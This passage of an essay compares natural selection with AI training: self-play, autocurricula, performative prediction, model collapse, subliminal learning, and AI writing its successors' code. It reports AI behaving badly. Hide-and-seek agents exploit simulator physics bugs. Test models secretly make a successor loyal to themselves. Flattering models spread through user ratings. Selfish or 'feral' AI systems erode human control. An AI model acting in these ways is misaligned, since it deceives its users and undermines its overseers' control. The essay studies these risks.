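KataGo's developers then added positions like these to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others, which were training repeatedly against new attackers and using a different kind of neural network. Some of the repairs stopped the attacks already found, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring attack. More self-play hadn't fixed the weakness because a program that rarely builds or attacks such rings gets little data about them.

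Evolution leaves similar gaps in defences. The forest birds of Guam evolved without tree-climbing snakes, and most of their species disappeared there after the brown tree snake arrived in the twentieth century. In both cases, earlier rivals had shaped the defences, and a newcomer used a method those rivals hadn't.

### Tasks that arise from other agents

Leibo and colleagues illustrate the value of rivals with a one-player version of Go in which the goal is to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to place stones along the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player produces a game that has occupied people for millennia. Without rivals, researchers who want learners to keep improving would have to build new tasks by hand, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem".

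An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of new tasks that arises because the learners keep changing one another's situation. Self-play in Go produces one, but the board and the rules stay the same. Agents that can move objects can also change their rivals' environment.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each moment, hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

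The agents went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders were locking boxes together to make shelters.
3. Roughly 75 million games later, seekers had learned to climb in by using ramps.
4. Hiders soon began to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter.
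6. Hiders locked all the boxes in place before they built.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride a box because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Other agents also found errors in the simulated physics, and some hiders escaped from the play area behind a shield of boxes.

The rewards didn't show this progress. The hiders' reward was still falling after they had learned to defend against box riding, probably because teams of one or two often couldn't lock every box in time. Baker and colleagues therefore gave trained agents five new tasks, such as returning to a starting point after locking a box. On three of the five, the hide-and-seek agents learned somewhat faster and scored somewhat higher than either agents trained from scratch or agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

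Hide-and-seek shows that competition can produce a sequence of tasks that the designers didn't plan, but not that such a sequence continues indefinitely. Baker and colleagues think this environment probably has no seventh stage. When they reduced the random variation in the walls and objects, fewer stages appeared. An autocurriculum requires something for the rivals to discover, which the designers had supplied here.

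### Learners that build the environment

Two earlier methods adjusted the learners' surroundings. In POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues published in 2019, simulated walking robots each train on their own obstacle course. The algorithm randomly changes courses that robots have learned to handle and keeps the new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also tries robots on one another's courses and moves a robot to a course if it does better there than the current robot. This lets a robot learn a skill on one course that it needs on another.

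Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced PAIRED in 2020. One learner designs a maze or similar environment, and two others try to solve it. The designer's reward is the second solver's score minus the first's, so if the second scores 0.8 and the first 0.3, the reward is 0.5. This difference estimates *regret*, which is how much better the first solver could have done. The reward is 0 for an impossible maze, because both solvers score 0, and for a trivial one, because both score 1. The designer therefore learns to build mazes that can be solved but that the first solver can't solve yet.

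Both methods choose from options that people defined, such as the roughness of the ground or the layout of a grid. A language model that writes code can choose from a much larger range. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them.

Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits several examples. The first task in the archive was a program that returns its input. In each round, the model sees some of its past tasks and proposes different ones. A Python interpreter runs each proposal and rejects programs that fail or give varying results. The model then tries to solve the remaining tasks, the interpreter checks its answers, and a single update trains the model both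 to propose tasks and to solve them.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds
- 1 − r̄ otherwise

If the solver makes eight attempts at a task and each succeeds with probability p, the proposer earns an average of (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This peaks at about 0.65 when p is roughly a quarter. If the solver improves until it succeeds 90% of the time, the same task earns only 0.1, so the proposer has to find something harder. The proposer's reward thus depends on the solver's current ability, much as the value of a bacterial toxin depends on how many rivals are immune.

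Zhao and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters, already trained to write code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on questions that people had collected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which it had not practised directly. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model appeared to stop improving, while the two larger ones kept improving beyond 200 training steps.

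The "zero" in the name refers to the training tasks, but the model had already learned from a large amount of human-written text and code. The gains depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B, which is of similar size, gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from a method that used human-written questions.

### Successors to Absolute Zero

A proposer rewarded when the solver fails can learn to write bad problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each statement the solver hadn't proved, a second model, the conjecturer, wrote a related but easier one. A third, the guide, scored how relevant and clear the new statement was. All three began as copies of one 7-billion-parameter model. The guide received a little extra training to make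 its answers readable and then stayed fixed.

The conjecturer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score, which is scaled from 0 to 1. If the solver proves a statement in two of eight attempts, the difficulty score is normally 0.75, so a guide score of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.675 and a guide score of 0.2 gives 0.15. The reward is zero for statements the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% of each batch.

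The method's estimated final success rate was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same statements. After 6.3 million proof attempts, the small model had proved more of these statements than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model because it had made roughly 1,900 attempts per target statement, including its attempts on invented statements.

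Without the guide, the conjecturer produced more statements that the solver could learn from, but the solver proved fewer of the targets. The invented statements were hard but not useful. More than 80% came to have conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. However, the guide had only a small effect on the final result. The solver proved an estimated 67.1% of targets with it, compared with 65.5% without it.

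Bailey and colleagues also tried a conjecturer that never learned. The solver soon mastered the kinds of statements this conjecturer wrote, and the supply of useful ones shrank. The solver did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than with either version of the trained conjecturer. This experiment is close to the selection test for organisms and their environments, because it removes the conjecturer's training and lets the solver learn as before. By that test, earlier training of the conjecturer produced part of the solver's later environment.

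That study used an existing program, the Lean checker, to judge its statements. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single model wrote complete environments as computer programs, including how each responds to actions and when it gives a reward. The model also wrote a hint for each environment and tried to solve it both with and without the hint. The gap between the two scores estimates regret, so the method doesn't need a second solver as PAIRED does. In one task about audio signals, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65, for an estimated regret of 0.35. The model's reward for designing an environment gave this gap a weight of 40%, and the other 60% favoured environments that the model solved about half the time.

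A 30-billion-parameter model trained on games it designed itself raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3. The same model reached 53.0 when trained on environments built by people, and the same score when trained on a fixed set that a stronger model, GPT-5.5, had written in advance. These results support the view that environments that adapt to the learner have an advantage over fixed ones. But the environments also differed in who wrote them and how, and for GPT-5.5's set and the other partial versions of the method, Liu and colleagues reported the best score reached at any point in training.

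Every round, the model saw new passages from a collection of 15,000 documents on mathematics and science. Without these passages, its average reached only 53.5, and late in training it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Without a memory of its earlier environments, the average reached 53.2. When the researchers removed both the memory and the designer's training, the average ended at 40.5, below where it had started.

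### How self-generated training stalls

These systems often generate tasks that are repetitive or uselessly difficult. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a pattern among methods like Absolute Zero in which performance rises quickly, then becomes unstable and collapses within a few rounds as the proposer increasingly generates trivial or impossible tasks.

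Generated tasks can look varied but still be repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two versions of this "Diversity Illusion". A program that checks for repetition only within the current batch can miss tasks repeated from earlier batches, and a program that compares wording can miss that two differently worded tasks require the same calculation. For example, a question about sharing apples and a question about dividing a bill may both test only division.

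The solver can cause a stall too. When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with a different method, its answers became nearly identical from one attempt to the next, so it proved most statements either every time or never. The conjecturer received no reward for either kind, so it stopped improving, and the system did no better than the solver trained alone.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a study arguing that collapse is the normal outcome unless two safeguards both hold: control over which data enter training, and a reward that depends on something outside the model. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) finds that once a model has learned what its own tasks can teach it, further training resembles *self-distillation*, in which a model learns to reproduce its own answers.

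Corpora and checkers postpone these failures, but the studies don't show that they prevent them permanently. Full SPADE was still performing well late in a 400-step run. Evolution has continued for billions of years, although a species can also stop changing or die out, and nobody needs any particular lineage to keep improving.

### What the designers keep fixed

| System | What earlier learning changes | What people supply |
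| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze agent | The corridors it sees | The mazes and the reward |
| AlphaZero | Its opponent | The rules of the game |
| Hide-and-seek | Opponents, and where they put the boxes | The objects, physics and visibility reward |
| Digital Red Queen | The archive of opponents | The simulator, fitness formula and language model |
| Absolute Zero | The programming tasks | Python and the reward formulas |
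| Bailey and colleagues' method | The practice statements | The target statements, the Lean checker and the guide's instructions |
| SPADE | The environments and their rewards | The documents, the designer's reward and the learning algorithm |

People wrote the rule for success in every system in the table, and the learner can't change it, whereas nobody wrote such a rule for natural selection. In both cases, rivals can change what it takes to succeed. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers changed what hiders had to do to stay hidden.

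Most of these systems also need a verifier, such as Python or Lean, to check whether an answer is right. *G-Zero* (2026) is an exception. One part of the system writes hints aimed at the model's weaknesses, and another learns from them. Because no outside checker judges the results, the method can work on open-ended writing. People still had to design the internal signal that replaces the checker, whereas in nature a bird that misjudges a branch falls whether or not anything checks its judgment.

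A verifier or simulator can also contain mistakes. From the designers' point of view, the simulator was flawed in letting agents ride boxes, because real boxes don't move that way. Organisms can't exploit an error in physics, because physics has no intended design that it could fail to match.

The machine systems differ most clearly from nature in keeping archives of past opponents. A Core War champion from the first round can compete unchanged in the tenth, whereas living hosts face the parasites that exist now. Nature has partial archives, such as dormant seeds and eggs that hatch after many years, but an extinct species doesn't return to compete with its rivals' descendants. Training against only the latest champion is therefore closer to evolution, and it produced more cycles than training against an archive.

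### The cost of running the environment

Simulating an environment takes computation that natural selection doesn't need, which affects estimates of how much computing it would take to repeat evolution and arrive at human-level intelligence. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra put the figure at about 10⁴¹ operations by adding up the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over roughly a billion years. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so the estimate implies an average of around 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second across the animal kingdom.

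That total covers nervous systems but leaves out the weather, the soil, and the chemistry of digestion and disease. If a simulation takes N steps, with b operations per step for the brains and e for everything else, the cost is:

C = N(b + e)

The total doubles to 2 × 10⁴¹ if e equals b, and rises to about 10⁴⁴ if e is a thousand times b. Nobody knows which value of e would be enough, because nobody knows how much physical detail evolution needed to produce intelligence.

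In Go, e is tiny because updating a board takes far less computation than running a large neural network. In Core War, the battles themselves take a lot of computation. Kumar and colleagues measure a program's performance by running it against 317 human-written opponents for 80,000 steps each, or about 25 million steps in total. They say these simulations take enough computation that predicting the results from a program's code would be useful, but their predictions were only moderately accurate.

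A self-generated environment also requires extra computation, because nobody can prepare it in advance. Developers can collect a fixed corpus once and use it for many models, but in self-play each change to the learner requires new games, and a larger archive means more opponents to run. A Core War battle against ten earlier champions has 11 programs in memory, compared with two in the first round.

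However, Cotra's total already includes part of an animal's environment, because it counts the computation done by the nervous systems of predators, prey and competitors. It leaves out their bodies, as well as plants, bacteria and the physical world. These omissions matter less to the extent that intelligence evolved in response to other animals' behaviour.

Engineers might also need much less than a copy of nature. They can use a simple simulator, calculate gradients instead of waiting for useful mutations, and start from a model trained on human text, as Absolute Zero and SPADE do. The figure of 10⁴¹ could therefore underestimate the computation needed to rerun evolution and still be more than is needed to build an intelligent machine.

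Simple simulators also limit how many strategies can emerge. The hide-and-seek agents took 31.7 billion frames of simulated play to reach their fourth stage, and the boxes and ramps probably allowed only two more strategies. A richer world might have allowed more, but each frame would have taken more computation.

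## Models whose outputs shape later training data

Designers of self-play and task-writing systems deliberately let a learner's past affect its future training. The same feedback can arise unplanned when people use a model, much as earthworms change the soil for their descendants without planning to. For example, a bank charges some applicants more interest because a model rates them as risky, the higher interest makes it harder for them to repay, and the bank trains its next model on the repayment records. Similarly, people publish text that chatbots generate on the web, where developers collect training data for later chatbots.

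### Performative prediction

*Performative prediction* is prediction in which deploying the model changes the data it will later be judged on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In ordinary training, D is the same whatever θ is. Here each model produces its own data, and retraining follows the rule:

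θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

Suppose a website forecasts attendance at a weekly market, and people like a crowd. Attendance varies, but averages 10 plus half the forecast. From time to time, the site replaces its forecast with the average attendance since the last change, which is the number that would have had the lowest squared error over that period. If the first forecast is 0, about 10 people come, so the site forecasts 10. About 15 people then come, and the next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, halving the distance to 20 each time.

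If every forecast visitor attracts 1.2 real ones instead of 0.5, the forecasts go from 0 to 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7 and keep growing. (A real market would run out of people.)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single model if:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes when the parameters or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1, which is why the forecasts converge with 0.5 and not with 1.2.

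The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and curves upwards everywhere, which isn't true of a neural network's loss. If any one of its assumptions fails, in some cases retraining never settles. For example, suppose all drivers avoid a road when a model puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and take it otherwise. A forecast of 100% empties the road, so the retrained model forecasts 0%. That fills the road again, and the forecasts keep alternating forever.

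### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces, so retraining it on that data changes nothing. They call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it produces.

In the market example, a forecast of 20 is both, because it matches the average attendance it causes and the random variation around that average is the same for every forecast. The two can differ if the prediction also affects how much the outcomes vary. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same formulas can describe loans.

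In a simple example, a bank's model predicts the risk of default for two equally large groups of borrowers. If it predicts 50% for everyone, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second default. Each 10 points added to a group's predicted risk raise its real risk by 2 points, because the bank charges higher interest, and lower predictions reduce it at the same rate. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the default rates that result. The optimal model, which has the lowest average squared error, predicts 83% and 17%, while the real rates are about 77% and 23%. Its error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Overstating the difference between the groups moves their real default rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict.

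A lender who cared about the borrowers would want neither model. The loss measures only prediction error, so a model can improve its score by making borrowers more predictable, even if more of the first group default.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the feedback is weak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that with stronger feedback, retraining can converge to the worst model available. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening when the model predicts 50%, and each 10 points added to the prediction add 6 points to the real probability. A model that predicts 100% makes the event happen 80% of the time, for a squared error of 0.20. Retraining then lowers the prediction to 80%, 68% and 61%, approaching 50%. Each new model fits the data produced under the previous model better than that model did, yet the error rises towards 0.25,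 the highest value possible here.

Selection among hawks and doves has the same property. A population with equal numbers of each is stable, although a population of only doves would earn twice as much per contest.

### Keeping the old data

In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when the developer uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one than when the developer uses the latest round alone.

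Suppose visitors to the market dislike crowds, and average attendance is 22 minus 1.2 times the forecast. The stable forecast is 10. Starting from 9, a site that uses only the latest data forecasts 11.2, 8.56 and 11.73, swinging further from 10 each time. A site that averages the data from every round forecasts 11.2, 9.88 and 9.97, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. If each forecast visitor instead attracts 1.2 more, the errors are all in the same direction, so averaging slows the growth of the forecasts but doesn't limit it.

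Khorsandi and colleagues keep old data in the training set. In the original theory, Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times gives the same distribution of data, so earlier deployments have no lasting effect on the world. This would correspond to setting d to 1 in the equation for organisms and their surroundings. But text can stay on the web for decades, so later models inherit the pages that earlier ones filled, much as worms inherit soil.

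### When model output replaces human data

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues studied a chain of generative models, each trained on data from the one before it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises their finding that the models gradually lost information about the real data over successive rounds. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

A toy model of language shows one cause of collapse in a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text, and the first model learns word frequencies by counting a sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain the word. If it doesn't, the model never writes the word, and neither does any later model in the chain. Losses like this continue until one word remains, a state that *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total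 collapse.

Population geneticists would recognise this as drift without mutation, where chance removes variants and nothing replaces them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly treats the parameters as a random walk, with each round of sampling adding another error to the last. Larger samples make each step smaller, and a bias in how the models learn speeds up the collapse.

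Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned whether new data would replace the old. They pointed out that training sets have grown over time, from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and presumably contain both human and machine text. They compared two chains of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. The first model in each chain was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one chain, each model's output replaced the previous dataset, while in the other it was added to all the earlier data.

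When each round's new data replaced the old data, the error on held-out stories rose from round to round at every model size. By the eighth round, one model's output included "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the new data was added to the old data instead, the error stayed the same or fell.

The accumulating chain also had more data to learn from, so the researchers ran a third version in which each dataset was just as large but came entirely from the latest model. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of text alone doesn't explain the difference. Keeping the original stories also helped.

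Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of linear models, where the error can be calculated exactly. If each model sees only the newest batch, every round adds the same amount of error. If batches accumulate, the batch in round i is only 1/i of the data, and its random error adds 1/i² to the total. Taking the first model's error as 1 gives the following totals:

| Data used for each new model | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
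| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest batch only | 10 | 100 |
| A growing dataset, all from the latest model | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all later batches | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last row never exceeds about 1.64, even though the original data make up only a hundredth of the total after 100 rounds. The early batches keep the model near the truth, and each later batch is too small a share of the data to move it far.

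Experiments on other kinds of data gave more mixed results. When data accumulated, the error stayed roughly constant for models of drug molecules but rose slowly for a model of human faces. Later faces still varied in features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared. When new data replaced the old instead, all the faces eventually looked alike. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention that quality fell quickly despite accumulation in another group's earlier experiment, which used a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset.

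### Where the dispute over collapse stands

Later work supports the basic contrast between replacing data and accumulating it, but also finds that accumulation can worsen performance. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites a result that the final model performs worse than one trained only on real data, because so much of the accumulated data is synthetic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews a version in which data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of them, and the error rises and then levels off. It also cites what it calls a robust negative result, that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that lasting stability may require fresh real data in every round.

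Some of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean error that grows without limit, and they acknowledge that others define it differently. A model whose error rises by half and then levels off has not collapsed in their sense, but a developer who hoped for improvement would still consider it a failure. In natural selection, the closest parallel to fresh real data is mutation or migration, which restore variants that drift removed.

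The experiments are also artificial in two ways. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, which serves as the real data, and every output went into the next dataset regardless of quality. People who publish machine-written text usually discard some of it first, and in Absolute Zero an interpreter checked the programming tasks before the model learned from them. This filtering adds selection to what would otherwise be drift. Whether it improves the data depends on what people or programs select for.

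### Traits that pass through data

Model collapse is a loss of information from one model to the next. A model can also pass particular traits to the next, even through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, to display some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The numbers contained no references to cats, but the student sometimes became obsessed with cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that, when asked for its favourite animal, answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

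Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, and a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Another group found it in a small Gemma model. It is less clear how widely the effect occurs. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and adjusting a small set of added ones. If that is right, the student's traits depend on how developers train it as well as on the data. But the paper concentrates on models whose parameters are public, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so its findings can't directly explain the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

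Subliminal learning matters to the comparison with evolution because it is a kind of heredity that a developer could overlook. Removing every mention of cats from the data would leave the trait in place. The result is narrow so far, since the student learned from one teacher's output, whereas web text comes from many people and models.

The way training text portrays AI can also affect a model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse after training on text about AI systems that behave badly. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems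 in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the acceptable action in the other's.

Each model then answered questions in which it was an AI assistant choosing between two options. In one question, it was designing its successor and could make the successor loyal either to its developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The table gives the share of harmful choices. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not in the second.

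| Pretraining text | Situations the documents covered | Situations they did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second set of questions is the better test, because a model could do well on the first by copying what AI systems did in nearly identical stories. On the second set, documents about well-behaved AI still had a large effect, but documents about harmful AI had none. Removing ordinary discussion of AI reduced harmful choices on both sets, which is the main evidence that existing web text makes models somewhat worse.

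Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, of the kind developers use after pretraining to make a model helpful and safe. On the first set of questions, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still made harmful choices only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on extra documents about harmful AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has learned to represent it clearly. The effect of pretraining text can therefore survive later training, but not always in the expected direction.

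These were small models choosing between two written options, and they might behave differently when they can act. For a deployed model to affect its successors in this way, its behaviour has to change what people write about AI, and that writing has to reach the next training set. Tice and colleagues tested only the half of this loop that comes after that. In a sense, though, they also built a complete loop, because other language models wrote all 15 million of the invented documents.

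### Models that build their successors

A language model can affect its successors more directly by writing the programs that train them. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that as of May, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The figure counts lines of code that became part of Anthropic's production systems. Executives have put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a model can write ten lines where two would do. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median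 estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Claude as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Much of the research still depended on people. In one project, groups of Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

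Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion for the next step better than the human's 64% of the time. The judge might favor suggestions from models like itself, so Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in that set. This makes bias less of a worry, but it doesn't show that the judge was right in the first set.

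In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (work AI does without human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it reaches AL4, meaning it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

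Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. The index draws on internal messages and other work records, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the system under study helped measure its own contribution. The rise is probably too large to be explained by rating errors alone, but the exact level is less reliable.

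METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since examined Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors.

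A doubling of speed is much less than the eightfold increase in code. One reason may be that the work people still do limits how fast the whole project can go. If AI did four fifths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would still take a fifth as long as before. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

A codebase largely written by Claude is an environment made by the model's predecessors, by the tests used earlier for dams and soil. It would be different if earlier models had been different, or if earlier training had not made them good programmers. It also persists, so a new model inherits programs from models that the company no longer uses, as in ecological inheritance. To the extent that these programs run the training, they can affect more than the data, because they can change the update rule S as well as E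 in the paired equations for a population and its environment. But none of these figures measures whether a successor resembles the model that wrote its code. Claude could write most of a training program to someone else's design without passing on any of its own preferences.

Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misaligned behaviour in current models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

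### Whether competition between models is natural selection

Models from different developers compete for users and investment, and developers copy the features that succeed, so a model can influence its competitors' successors as well as its own. Dan Hendrycks regards this competition as natural selection, and argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it will favour selfish AI systems.

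AI models meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, since they differ from one another, some are used and imitated more than others, and new models resemble the ones they are based on. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's case, defines selfish traits as those that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. An AI system can have such a trait without wanting anything. One of the overview's examples is a system that helps people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand. It counts as selfish because it has reduced human control.

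Boudry and Friederich see this as a marginal case of selection, because developers choose with foresight what to copy, and they deny that selfishness follows from it. They compare it to domestication, in which breeders favoured docile animals over those that looked after themselves at people's expense. A company can likewise keep obedient models and discard the rest. If customers also want obedient models, even fierce competition might make models more docile.

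A developer that chooses which models to copy still doesn't control every trait that spreads. Suppose half of its candidate models flatter their users, and it copies models according to user ratings. If the ratings lead it to copy flattering models 1.5 times as often as the others, their share rises from 50% to 60%, 69% and 77% over three rounds. Flattery spreads, though nobody at the company chose it, because it is correlated with high ratings, just as deeper beaks spread along with longer ones in the example of correlated traits. Subliminal learning would make this harder to notice, because a trait could be copied through data that show no sign of it.

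Foresight still makes a difference, because the developer, unlike a population of birds, can discover the flattery, test for it and remove it in the next round. Whether competition favours traits that harm people therefore depends on whether developers can detect those traits and whether they can reject them without losing ground to competitors. Hendrycks has a stronger case on the second point, because if a cautious company loses customers to a less cautious one, the market also selects among developers. Anthropic gives a similar reason for wanting a pause to include its rivals, saying that if it stopped alone, it would mainly change which company was in front.

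Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision, they would compete much more as organisms do, and selfish traits could spread. Claude's work at AL4 falls short of that, because a person supervises it and people still choose most of the goals. At AL5, an AI system would find a problem, develop a solution and put it into use with no human involved. Developers could still decide which finished models to release, but they would have made fewer of the choices that shaped those models.

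## Genomes, brains and culture as the things being trained

A developer who builds a new model from an old one can copy every parameter the old one learned. Human parents pass on genes but cannot copy what their brains have learned, so each child must learn a language, skills and customs, mostly from people who learned them earlier. Anyone comparing evolution to training therefore has to specify whether the trained network corresponds to the genome, the brain, or the culture from which brains learn.

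### Two levels of learning

Selection adjusts the genomes of a population once per generation. Each person's genome guides the growth of a brain, which keeps adjusting its connections for decades. When the person dies, most of what the brain learned disappears. Ordinary neural network training has only one level, because gradient descent directly adjusts the network that acts. The developer can also keep the trained network.

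Some researchers train networks on two levels, which they call meta-learning. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, describes it as an outer loop around an inner one. In the inner loop, a learning rule changes a network's parameters step by step, starting from θ₀. In the outer loop, the researcher discards the trained network, adjusts θ₀ and the learning rule according to how the run went, and starts again. In the biological version, each run of the inner loop is a lifetime and each step of the outer loop is a generation.

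Grimmer uses this structure to model childhood. At each step n the child attempts a task, and a failure may be fatal. If s(θₙ) is the chance of surviving step n, the chance F of surviving childhood is given by:

ln F = Σ ln s(θₙ)

The sum covers every step, so fitness depends on how the child does throughout childhood as well as on its final skill. Suppose two children learn a skill that raises their chance of surviving each year from 90% to 99%, one after the first year and the other after the fifth. Over ten years, the fast learner has an 82% chance of surviving and the slow learner 56%, while a child born with the skill would have a 90% chance. Selection therefore favours fast learning, and favours inborn skill even more when genes can supply it.

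### What a genome can carry

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most about 750 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections among 86 billion neurons. Identifying one of those neurons takes about 36 bits, so a full list of where each connection leads would be about 600,000 times too large for the genome. Neuroscientists call this limit the *genomic bottleneck*.

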